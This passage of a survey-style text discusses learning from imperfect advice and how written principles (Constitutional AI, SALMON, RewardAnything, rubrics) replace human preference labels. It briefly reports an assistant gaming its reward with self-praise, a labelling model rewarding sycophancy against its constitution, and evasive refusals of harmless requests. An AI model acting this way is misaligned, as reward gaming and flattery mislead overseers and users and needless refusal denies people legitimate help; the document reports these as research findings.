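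The learner can give the second half of its weight only to sets of ten features or fewer, instead of to all 2¹⁰⁰ sets. If the true set is one of these, it needs 686 judgements when the advice is wrong. If the advice is nearly right, the learner can do better still by giving a third of its weight to the advised sets, a third to sets that include exactly one unlisted feature, and a third to all sets. It then needs 221 judgements if the list is correct, 311 if the list omits one feature, and 1,469 if the list is useless.

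The learner can rely on an advised set that passes this test even if some of the advice is false. The counting argument limits the chance that any candidate with an error above ε fits all the judgements, wherever the candidate came from. A set that ignores the reference number has a 4% error, so it may well pass at a 5% tolerance, where that error is acceptable. At a 1% tolerance, the test takes 1,063 judgements, and such a set has less than a one in a billion billion chance of fitting them all. These limits apply only to replies from the stream that supplied the test.

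Protecting against wrong advice takes more human feedback when the answers are noisy. No candidate then fits every judgement, so the learner has to decide how many contradictions should outweigh the advice.

### Testing the advice, then searching near it

Advice about quantities is rarely exactly right, so it is more useful to ask how far off it is. In *Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice*, Bhattacharyya, Choo and colleagues (2024) study a learner that sees random draws of d measurements. In the simpler of their two problems, each measurement varies independently around an unknown average, following a bell curve. The learner has to estimate the averages, and its advice is a guess at each one. Without advice, it needs on the order of d/ε² draws, the same as for the yes/no variables discussed earlier, with ε again a distance between distributions.

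Their later work on those yes/no variables uses essentially the same procedure:

1. The learner splits the d variables into blocks. For each block, it tests whether the advice lies within a small distance of the truth, then within twice that distance, and so on until a test passes. All the blocks share the same draws.
2. It combines the results into an upper limit, λ, on the advice's total error, meaning the sum of the absolute errors in all d guesses.
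3. If λ is less than ε√d, it collects about λ²/ε⁴ further draws. Among all estimates whose total difference from the advice is at most λ, it chooses the one that fits these draws best.
4. Otherwise it discards the advice, collects about d/ε² draws and takes the plain averages.

Testing takes few draws because it measures only the size of the error, not its location. Testing all d variables together takes the √d/ε² draws mentioned earlier. But the test measures straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared errors), and the total error can be up to √d times larger. With an upper limit that loose, the search in step 3 would need more draws than learning without advice. The learner therefore tests in blocks of k variables, where the two measures differ by a factor of at most √k.

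The procedure uses total error because a bound on it leaves far fewer candidates, and the number of draws needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, as it did with ln|H| earlier. If the only guarantee is that the truth lies within some straight-line distance of the advice, the number of distinguishable candidates grows exponentially with d. Choosing among them then takes a number of draws proportional to d, so the advice saves little. If the total error is at most λ, there are about d^(cλ²/ε²) candidates, for some constant c. The logarithm of that number grows only with log d, and dividing it by ε² shows that the search takes about λ²/ε⁴ draws, ignoring the log d factor.

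In full, and apart from constants and logarithms, the learner needs

(d/ε²) × (d^(−η) + min{1, Δ²/(d^(1−4η)ε²)})

draws. Here Δ is the true total error of the advice, and η is a setting between 0 and ¼ that fixes the saving the learner aims for. If Δ is below ε × d^((1−5η)/2), the number of draws falls by a factor of about d^η. If the advice is terrible, the minimum equals 1 and the total stays within a constant and logarithmic factors of the unadvised number.

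The learner doesn't need to be given Δ in advance, because the test estimates it. Having Δ wouldn't help much either, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that even a learner given a limit on Δ needs close to d/ε² draws in the worst case once that limit reaches ε√d.

In their harder problem, the learner must also estimate how the measurements vary together, which takes on the order of d²/ε² draws without advice. With a guess at this pattern, about d^(2−η)/ε² draws are enough if the guess's total error, on a suitably rescaled measure, is below ε × d^(1−η), where η can be anything up to 1.

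### What this means for a survey of preferences

The yes/no version applies naturally to preferences. Each draw is one customer's answers to d questions, such as "Do you want an apology?" or "Do you want a phone call?" The advice is a guess at the share of customers who would say yes to each question. The firm wants to learn the true shares by questioning as few customers as possible.

The guesses have to be very accurate. With 10,000 questions and ε = 0.05, the threshold for total error, ε√d, is 5. The advice would reach it with an error of 0.05 percentage points on every question, or with errors of 50 points on ten questions and none on the rest. To cut the number of customers by 60%, the total error has to be below 0.5, which allows a 50-point mistake on only one question. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. Advice that is right about almost everything can therefore be useful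 despite a few bad mistakes, but small errors on every question may make it worthless.

The yes/no version also requires every true share to lie between some τ and 1 − τ. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a bound in which the allowed total error shrinks in proportion to τ³. If all the shares lie between 25% and 75%, the allowed error is 64 times smaller than the figures above. The true requirement may be milder, since this limit is only what their proof requires.

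Some such condition is unavoidable. They construct a case in which almost nobody says yes to anything. With the same d and ε, the advice gives the share of customers who say yes to each question as one in 200,000, but for some questions the true share is one in 100,000. The total error is at most 0.05, yet identifying those questions takes on the order of d/ε customers, or 200,000. The learner has to wait for the rare yes answers, and knowing that the advice is nearly right doesn't make them arrive sooner.

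The survey differs from preference learning in several ways. It estimates how common each answer is in a population, while the learner in the running example has to judge replies it hasn't seen. Every customer also answers every question, so nobody has to decide which cases to ask about. The survey has no equivalent of the margin and connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues found to matter for comparisons between replies. The theorem also assumes that the answers are independent. Customers who want an apology may well be more likely to want a phone call too, and a learner could learn faster by using such connections, but this procedure ignores them.

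### Other people's judgements as advice

A firm may have plenty of judgements from people whose opinion it doesn't fully trust. For example, its complaints manager has time to judge a few hundred replies, but temporary staff could judge a hundred thousand. If the learner pools them all, the temporary staff's judgements will outweigh the manager's. The learner can instead treat the temporary staff's judgements as advice about what the manager wants.

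Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, work out when this helps. In their example, an experienced doctor's judgements are scarce, but a student doctor's are plentiful and serve as a proxy, a substitute for the preference the learner is trying to learn. Two patients in their twenties have headaches every morning. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor recognises a possible sign of something serious and orders a blood test. The student's prescription is wrong, but like the experienced doctor, the student groups the two patients together.

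Zhu and colleagues set four conditions:

- The student and the expert group cases in the same way. Whenever one of them would respond identically to two patients, so would the other.
- Every response that the expert gives is one that the student might also give, though perhaps to a different patient.
- A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe the range of the student's responses.
- If the student responds to two patients in similar ways, the expert doesn't respond to them in very different ways.

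Under these conditions, the learner can work in two stages. It first trains a model on the student's judgements, which teaches the model how to group cases and express responses. It then freezes the parts of the model that do this and uses the expert's judgements to train only a small adapter, which changes the response each group receives. In the example, the adapter would learn to replace painkillers with a blood test for patients with morning headaches.

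The adapter works with D coordinates, while a learner without the proxy must use every dimension of a general-purpose description of the prompts. In the bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive, the number of expert judgements grows roughly as (1/ε)^(D + 2), where ε is the error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of judgements by a little over 32 with three dimensions and by more than 10³⁰⁰ with 1,000.

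These bounds are a poor guide to how many judgements are needed in practice. With one dimension, an error of 0.1 and every unspecified constant set to one, the formula still gives about 660,000 expert judgements. As with the earlier formulas, the numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so comparing them doesn't prove that fewer judgements are needed. The calculation also assumes that the first stage recovers the frozen parts perfectly, which is reasonable only if there are very many cheap judgements. The result is useful mainly for its conditions, which a firm can use to decide whose judgements to collect.

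The most important condition is that the proxy must notice the distinctions that matter to the expert. Suppose the temporary staff treat a letter that threatens to sue like any other complaint, while the manager handles it differently. The frozen part of the model then represents both kinds of letter identically, and no adapter can separate them. As with the missing reference number, more of the manager's judgements won't remove the error. Zhu and colleagues think the conditions are plausible when the proxy is a student doctor, but not when the proxies are crowd workers with no medical background.

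In slides for the published version, Zhu and colleagues reduce the four conditions to three. The proxy no longer has to treat two cases alike whenever the expert does, but it must still distinguish any cases that the expert distinguishes. Their toy example is a proxy that ranks three possible responses in the same order as the expert, but less decisively.

The learner still needs some judgements from the expert, however many it has from the student. Without the expert's judgements, it can at best reproduce the student's, and it cannot tell where the student is wrong.

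### Advice that only changes the order of exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so it can test advice by trying what the advice discourages. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues use this in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to build an agent that learns the best behaviour whatever advice it gets. They write the advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what should happen over time, such as "get the key and then go to the door" or "always avoid nails".

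Their agent moves around a grid. It loses one point for each move and ten for stepping on nails, and earns 1,000 for reaching the final door with a key. The agent builds on R-MAX, a standard method that treats every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps heading for the nearest untried action. With advice, it heads instead for the untried action that looks most likely to make progress on the advice, and tries actions that seem to violate the advice only once no others are left.

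Advice therefore changes the order in which the agent tries actions but never rules any out. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that the agent eventually finds the best behaviour if each action always has the same result in the same situation. The agent keeps exploring until it has tried every action it can reach, and by then it knows the whole grid and can calculate the best route. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, claimed nearly the same for worlds with an element of chance, but the later paper leaves that case open.

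In one test, the agent received deliberately bad advice to visit every nail. It did badly at first and then recovered. Agents with sensible advice, to fetch the key and go to the door, soon found a reasonable route. But they took longer than agents with no advice to find the best one, because they spent less time exploring nearby squares. If the agent had treated this advice as a strict rule, it could have settled for the shortest route through the key to the door, which crosses nails.

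On ten larger maps where falling into a hole ended the attempt, agents without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Agents advised only to collect keys and go to doors never reached it either, because they always fell into a hole first. Agents did much better when the advice also warned about nails and holes.

The guarantee depends on the agent trying everything, including the holes, and a warning only delays this until the agent has nothing better left to try. That is acceptable in a simulated grid, where a fall only loses the agent 1,000 points and rewards arrive without any human work, but a firm couldn't let an assistant promise delivery dates to real customers just to check that the rule against it was sound.

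### Overrated and underrated options

When an agent loses something with every bad action, its designers need to know how much wrong advice can add to those losses. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) measures the losses as regret. The advice consists of predicted Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

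The simplest version has only one situation. Suppose the firm has 100 reply templates, sends one to each customer and receives a satisfaction score. One template scores 1 on average and the others 0.995. The advice predicts a score for each template, and exactly one prediction is wrong.

A wrong prediction about an inferior template does little harm. If it is too high, the firm tries that template, sees its real score and stops using it. But if the advice wrongly puts the best template at 0.995 like all the others, it gives no clue to which template is best, even though the other 99 predictions are correct. Golowich and Moitra show that regret is then of the order of A/Δ, where A is the number of options and Δ is the gap in score, which is no better than with no advice. When the mistake concerns an inferior template, regret is of the order of 1/Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret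 is 20,000 when the mistake concerns the best template and 200 when it concerns an inferior one.

The direction of the errors in the advice therefore matters more than their number. Golowich and Moitra assume that in every situation, the advice doesn't underestimate at least one nearly optimal action by much. They call this condition approximate distillation. When it holds, their regret bound depends on the number of actions in the "fooling set" instead of the number of all possible actions. The fooling set is roughly the actions that the advice overrates enough to make them look as good as the best one.

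An agent that follows the advice never tries an underrated option, just as the learner with ten questions never removed the reference number. The agent therefore has to ignore the advice some of the time. In the version with templates, it does so for the first λT of its T choices. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is then at most √(λAT) + √(GT) if the advice doesn't underrate the best template, where G is the number of inferior templates that look at least as good as the best one. With arbitrary advice, its regret is at most √(AT/λ).

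Suppose the firm sends a million letters, sets λ at 1% and gets advice with no overrated templates. The formulas give a regret of 1,000 with this advice, 10,000 with no advice and 100,000 with the worst advice. Setting λ higher limits the damage from bad advice but also reduces the gain from good advice. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies the same trade-off for an agent that also knows something about how its advice was produced.

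Guarding against wrong advice takes much more feedback here than the 14 judgements in the running example. A random judgement in that example tests every candidate at once, including the ones the advice ruled out, but a template's score provides information only about that template. The firm therefore has to use templates it believes are worse to check that they are.

### Errors that the test rarely meets

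Suppose the reference number is missing from only one reply in 5,000. The list that omits it is then wrong on one reply in 10,000. The 213 judgements that protect the learner at a 5% tolerance have about a 2% chance of including such a reply. Finding one with 95% probability takes about 30,000 random judgements, or 250 hours of marking. A firm that sends a million letters a year would make the mistake about a hundred times.

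Treating the advice as a prior doesn't help with this. Until one of her judgements contradicts the advice, the advised set and the true set fit her judgements equally well, and the learner picks the advised set because it has more weight. The guarantee still holds even if the mistake is a breach of the law, because an error rate of one in 10,000 is well within the tolerance.

The staff member's own mistakes can then hide the few real contradictions that turn up. If she answers wrongly once in a hundred, 30,000 judgements will include about 300 mistakes and reveal only three real errors in the advice. The firm can ask two colleagues to judge each disputed reply again and keep only the disputes where both agree with her. This takes about 600 more judgements and should remove nearly all of the false alarms, as long as the colleagues don't make the same mistakes. If all three share a misconception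 with the person who wrote the list, there may be no dispute to examine.

The replies can also change after the test. If no kind of reply becomes more than w times as common, the learner's error rate can rise to at most w times its old level, but w may be large. If a product recall takes the kind of letter that the list mishandles from one in 10,000 to one in 50, errors become 200 times as common, although the list passed its test. Customers can cause a similar shift on purpose. Once a few discover that a certain phrase gets an undeserved refund, others will start using it, and the 30,000 replies in the test may not have contained it.

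## How much human labelling have written principles replaced in language models?

The learners in the previous sections needed someone to turn the staff member's page into a list of features, a constraint or a prior. A language model can read the page directly and judge replies in her place. Since 2022, developers have used models this way to replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF.

### How a principle becomes a label

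Suppose a customer complains to a firm about a late parcel, and the firm's assistant drafts two replies. The firm gives a labelling model the complaint, a principle ("Choose the reply that deals with the complaint before it offers a discount") and the two drafts, marked A and B. The text ends with "The answer is", and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If A gets a probability of 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the firm ignores all other words and records a preference for A of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

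The firm repeats this for thousands of letters and trains a reward model on the results. If t is the recorded preference for A, training adjusts the rewards to reduce

−t ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − t) ln P(B preferred to A),

where both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. For a single pair, this quantity is lowest when the formula also gives A a 75% chance, which takes a reward gap of about 1.1. A person's choice enters the same expression with t equal to 1 or 0, so the rest of RLHF stays as it was. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

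In the basic version, the reward model is trained only on letters, replies and recorded preferences, not the principle itself. Those preferences depend partly on the principle and partly on what the labelling model had already learned about complaints, discounts and good manners.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used this method at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, but replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

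Training began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful. The model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. A second model, which had only been pre-trained, then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. This second model produced two answers to each prompt, and a labelling model chose between them using one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

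The reward model learned from these labels together with human ones:

| Data for the reward model | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to draw out harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |

People therefore still made 43% of the comparisons. The model's comparisons would have taken people about 1,520 hours at 30 seconds each, but the method probably saved less than that. Machine labels are cheap, so the team had no reason to find out how few would be enough, and they said RLHF usually uses tens of thousands of human labels.

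Sixteen sentences could in theory replace that many. The principle quoted has about 140 characters, including its opening question. At one bit per character, sixteen principles of that length carry about 2,300 bits, so under the earlier ceiling they could replace up to about 32,000 error-free judgements at a 5% tolerance. Many of the principles nearly repeat one another, which lowers the figure.

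Crowdworkers tested the result by talking to 24 versions of the assistants and making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the assistants trained on machine labels less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

This comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. The workers who supplied them had chosen the more harmless answer, which tended to reward evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, the team told workers that if both answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained its objections. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the score of the assistant trained on human labels. The result shows that it is useful to be able to change an objective by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting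 all the labels again, but not that the principles worked as well as human labels collected under the new instructions would have.

The team also compared the judges directly, on 438 pairs of answers that it had written and ranked. In some pairs, the lower-ranked answer was the evasive one. Pre-trained models that reasoned before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models larger than 52 billion parameters would match them.

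In the rewriting stage, the team varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on how harmless the answers were. That is less surprising if the extra principles mostly restated the first few. The test didn't vary the number of human labels, so it can't show how many labels each principle replaced.

### Removing the helpfulness labels

Dromedary, a 2023 assistant built on Meta's pre-trained LLaMA-65b, used no human comparisons. People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for it, including under 200 sample prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. The model generated more prompts, answered them guided by the principles and examples, and then trained on those answers so that it could give similar ones without the principles.

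Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *SALMON* that self-training of this kind had lagged behind RLHF. They added machine-labelled comparisons, with principles covering helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. Their assistant, Dromedary-2, used 6 worked examples and 31 principles.

Their reward model also takes principles as input. For each pair of answers, the labelling model scores how strongly it prefers one answer under each principle. The team averages this score over both orders of the answers, because models tend to favour one position. They then attach a random handful of principles to the pair, turn some into their opposites, and label the pair according to the principle with the largest score. A reward model trained on these examples has to take the attached principles into account.

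This let the researchers correct the assistant during training. When it learned to raise its reward with tricks such as praising itself at the end of an answer, they added a principle against the trick. In ordinary RLHF, developers deal with such tricks by collecting new comparisons, which Meta's team did every week for LLaMA-2.

Sun and colleagues compare the assistants on MT-Bench, a set of mostly open-ended questions:

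| Assistant | Human demonstrations | Human comparisons | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco (65b) | 9,846 | 0 | 6.4 |
| OpenAssistant (30b) | 69,614 | 39,670 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (70b) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 6.9 |
| Dromedary-2 (70b) | 6 | 0 | 7.4 |

Guanaco was trained without comparisons and on an older base model, yet it scored only half a point less than LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench. Either the 1.4 million comparisons used to train LLaMA-2-Chat taught it mainly things that MT-Bench doesn't measure, or the training made poor use of them, like the learner in the running example that needed 1,447 judgements. So although LLaMA-2-Chat and Dromedary-2 started from the same pre-trained model, their scores don't show that Dromedary-2's 31 principles replaced 1.4 million comparisons.

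The scores also do not measure how much people would have preferred Dromedary-2. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models to grade answers on the benchmark because human ratings are expensive and laborious to collect.

### Reward models that accept new principles

A firm that wants brief replies from its complaints assistant and detailed ones from its research assistant would normally collect a separate set of comparisons for each. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to apply whatever principle it receives at the time of use, including principles that were not in its training data.

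They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 of them for testing. Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked sets of replies under each principle. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking on which enough models agreed, for example three of the four. This produced about 4,000 training rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, and no person labelled or checked any of them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a reward model, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, to reproduce the rankings.

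Two human annotators checked each ranking for the test set, and the team kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which took at least 2,004 checks in total. On the 50 new principles, the reward model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and between 63.0% and 71.4% for three conventional reward models. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, but it was one of the four models whose scores had produced the test rankings.

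Yu and colleagues tested the models on RM-Bench, an existing test, and gave every model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of length and style. Their reward model scored 86.4%, compared with 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. The reward model's lead over the other models was largest on pairs where the wrong answer was longer and better presented. It scored 84.4% on those pairs, and the next best model scored 76.7%.

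When the team removed the principles from both training and use, accuracy on the new principles fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. This confirms that the reward model relies on the principles, but it doesn't measure how many labels they save. The correct order of two replies in this test depends on the principle, so a model without it lacks information about which standard applies. To measure the labels saved, researchers would need to fix one principle and count how many judgements a conventional reward model needs to do equally well.

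The team then used the reward model to retrain Qwen3-8B with a single new principle, 2,000 prompts and no new comparisons. The principle was to refuse gently while offering alternatives, and to refuse fewer harmless requests. The retrained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than either the original or a version trained with a conventional reward model, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers on MT-Bench. Since GPT-4.1 had also helped to label the reward model's training data, any bias it has could have influenced both the training and the evaluation.

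### Rubrics derived from a few judgements

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) derive the advice from the judgements. Their method, Auto-Rubric, produces a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria for scoring an output.

For each judged pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain why one reply is better. A judge, whose weights stay fixed throughout, then applies the criteria to the same pair, and the model revises them if the judge picks the wrong reply. The method then builds a small, varied set from all the criteria so far. It repeatedly adds the criterion that most increases the coding rate, a measure of how much distinct content a set covers, and stops when further criteria add too little. The resulting rubric settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria grouped under five headings.

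With this rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge picks the better reply. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in the data required.

But the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 6.54 points, so the model must have scored about 74.4% with no rubric and no pairs, already within four points of the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The labels on 70 pairs also carry at most 70 bits, enough for about a dozen words of text at one bit per character. They could help the method choose among criteria that a language model had proposed, but the language model must have supplied most of the content of a rubric with 60 criteria.

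The 370,000-fold figure also compares numbers of pairs, regardless of whether people or models labelled them. Xie and colleagues derived rubrics from two sources, one labelled by people and the other by GPT-4, so even the 70 pairs are not always human judgements.

### A constitution with adjustable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, apply the idea to a much longer document, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to matter or that they wanted to adjust.

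They worked with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of replies on the 89 items and separately ranked the same replies using the constitution. The team then found the item weights that best reproduced the ranking. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the first section, but no person had to judge any replies to produce it. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with safety, the rewards fitted for Gemma and Qwen agreed with established reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other tasks.

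Written principles save labour mainly when developers change the balance they want between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful but also more harmful, including on kinds of request absent from the training. With an ordinary reward model, each new balance would generally require new comparisons.

The weights also showed where the labelling had gone wrong. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means rating a text more highly because the user likes it, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. A model can therefore be given a principle and still make choices that violate it. In a conventional reward model, the mistake would have stayed hidden among billions of parameters. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced the reward with a penalty, the trained models' ratings depended much less on the user's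 opinion.

They also suggest that developers could fit the weights to human preferences. This might take few enough labels to be practical. At the rate quoted earlier for noiseless comparisons, learning 89 weights takes about 1,840 comparisons at the usual tolerances, while learning 4,000 takes about 80,000, both multiplied by the same unspecified constant. A rubric could therefore remove the need for most human labels without letting a model choose the weights. This depends on the 89 items covering what people care about, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may push a model towards behaviour that the rubric leaves out.

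### Fewer labels or less human feedback?

Most of the systems above use few or no human preference labels in the last stage of their development, but people gave feedback at several earlier points.

| System | Human comparisons used to fit the reward | Other human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 135,296 | 18,409 comparisons in the final tests |
| SALMON | None | Inspection of outputs to find the assistant's tricks |
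| RewardAnything | None | At least 2,004 checks of the test set |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 or none, depending on the source | The labels in the test sets |
| Gaebler and colleagues | None | Repeated revision of the rubric |

The labelling model may itself have been trained on human feedback. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier RLAIF work for starting from models that had already been through RLHF. RewardAnything learned from four assistants that had been trained extensively before release, and such training normally includes human preferences. Its 173,000 pairs may therefore indirectly reflect many earlier human judgements.

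Constitutional AI offers some evidence on how much this matters. It compared using a model that had only been pre-trained as the labeller with using the helpful RLHF model, which reasoned before it chose. Labels from the RLHF model produced an assistant that was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The earlier human comparisons therefore don't seem to have been essential to the labelling. They still influenced the answers being compared, because the RLHF model had written the revisions that the assistant first learned from.

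Whether to count these older judgements depends on the question. A firm adapting an existing assistant needs to know how many new judgements to pay for, so it can ignore those used to train the model it starts with. The older judgements count if the question is whether written principles could replace human feedback altogether. SALMON comes closest to testing that, because it started with a model that had only been pre-trained.

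Researchers also give feedback that no one counts. When Constitutional AI's assistant became too harsh, the team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. Sun and colleagues read outputs to find the self-praise and other tricks before writing principles against them. These judgements come from people who know the project well, so a few may be worth many from crowdworkers.

A cleaner experiment would vary the principles, the human judgements and the labelling model's history independently, using the same prompts and replies throughout:

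| What to vary | Settings | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | To see how accuracy grows with human judgements |
| Text given to the labelling model | "Which reply is better?", the principles, or equally long principles on another subject | To separate the content of the principles from what the model already knows |
| Labelling model | Before and after RLHF | To reveal the contribution of older human feedback |

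The saving is then the difference in how many human comparisons are needed to reach the same accuracy. If 1,000 comparisons with the principles give the same accuracy as 10,000 without them, the principles have saved 9,000 comparisons. The saving could be smaller at higher accuracy if the principles are slightly wrong, as happened with the missing reference number.

The people who label the training pairs and those who judge the results should follow the same instructions, which would avoid the problem with evasive answers. Measuring an accuracy of around 75% to within two percentage points takes about 1,800 fresh human comparisons, though all the conditions can share them. The experiment should also include a preference that the labelling model is unlikely to hold already, such as an odd house rule. On ordinary helpfulness, a good model may label almost as well without the principles, in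 which case adding them would save little human labelling.

### The limit on savings in testing

A firm could also use a machine judge to measure how good its assistant is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the assistant can at most halve the number of human judgements needed.

Suppose 90% of the assistant's replies are acceptable. To estimate this share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, a person has to mark about 865 random replies. A machine judge could mark a million at little cost, but its average mark may be too high or too low, and more marks won't correct that. The firm can correct it with a method called prediction-powered inference:

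1. The machine judge marks a very large number of replies, and the firm takes the average.
2. A person and the judge both mark a smaller random set.
3. The firm adds the average difference between the person's marks and the judge's marks to the first average.

The result is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. A refined version gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative, so it never does worse than human marks alone. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method has lower variance when the marks are yes or no and the method treats the judge as a black box.

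The number of human marks required is proportional to the variance that remains in the person's answer after the judge has given its mark. The proof for judges that give graded scores shows most simply why at least half of it remains:

1. Convert each of the judge's marks into the probability t that a reply with that mark is acceptable. The variance remaining in the person's answer is then t(1 − t).
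2. If the judge guessed the person's answer at random with these probabilities, it would be wrong with probability 2t(1 − t). The remaining variance is therefore half of this error rate.
3. Let b be the share of replies that are acceptable. A judge that is no more accurate than the assistant has an average error rate of at least 1 − b, so the average remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Without the judge, the variance is b(1 − b). The judge therefore leaves at least a share 1/(2b) of it, and this is never below one half.

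A separate proof shows that a judge giving only yes-or-no marks also satisfies step 3 if it agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the assistant is right.

At b = 0.9, the judge leaves at least 56% of the variance, so the firm still needs about 481 human marks. A judge that rejects every bad reply and an equal number of good ones reaches this minimum, and it agrees with the person 90% of the time. A judge that accepts everything agrees just as often, but its marks save no human work. Developers often justify machine judges by how often they agree with people, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many human marks a judge will save.

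Using the judge without correction can reverse the ranking of assistants. Suppose several assistants answer correctly wherever the judge would, and some also answer correctly where the judge would be wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the best assistant last.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With yes/no marks, the best possible saving was below a factor of two, and often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the best possible saving was below a factor of two for all six models.

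A better judge can save more human marks. If it makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many it rises to twenty. A judge can be this much better when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The limit also assumes that the firm knows nothing beforehand about the judge's mistakes. Suppose it knew that the judge rejects every bad reply and one good reply in nine. If the judge rejected 20% of replies, the firm could calculate that 10% were bad without any human marks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that builds the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval into the estimate. But those rates can differ between assistants, and measuring them again takes human marks.

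The theorem applies to evaluation, not training. An evaluation has to produce an unbiased number, while a reward model can learn the right preference from labels that are often wrong. If a machine mislabels one case in ten at random, the learner in the running example needs 3,616 labels instead of 1,447 perfect ones, but the extra labels cost almost nothing. Constitutional AI could therefore train its assistant without any human harmlessness labels and not contradict the theorem. If the machine's errors are systematic, however, the reward model learns them too. The firm then needs human judgements to discover them, and a judge who makes the same errors as the labelling model won't help.

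## Does teaching a model the reasons for its rules reduce the examples it needs?

A developer with a specification still has to train a model to follow it, usually by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations written by another model. These demonstrations can fit more than one rule. Suppose every parcel the assistant refunds is both late and cheap, and every parcel it doesn't refund is neither. A model could learn to refund late parcels, cheap parcels, or only parcels that are both, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show which rule is right.

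Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage of training to settle such questions. It comes between pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of ordinary text, and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on a large, varied set of generated documents that discuss its specification and the reasons for it. The model is then fine-tuned on the demonstrations as usual.

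The documents resemble ordinary writing, such as articles and reports, rather than conversations with an assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude models. When they rewrote the documents as chats, the models learned the contents of the constitution less well. This may be because models learn most of their facts from documents during pretraining, while chats mainly teach them how to use those facts.

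### Two values from the same cheese examples

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on the same demonstrations, in which an assistant expresses preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The copies differed only in the documents they had been trained on beforehand. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for things associated with American culture. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the first set tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

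The demonstrations fit both values, as well as a taste in cheese that extends to nothing else. No number of cheese examples can distinguish these three explanations, just as no number of comparisons could show that a person tends to pick the reply she likes less. The usual error tolerance doesn't help either, because it covers only cases like those in training, where all three explanations are correct.

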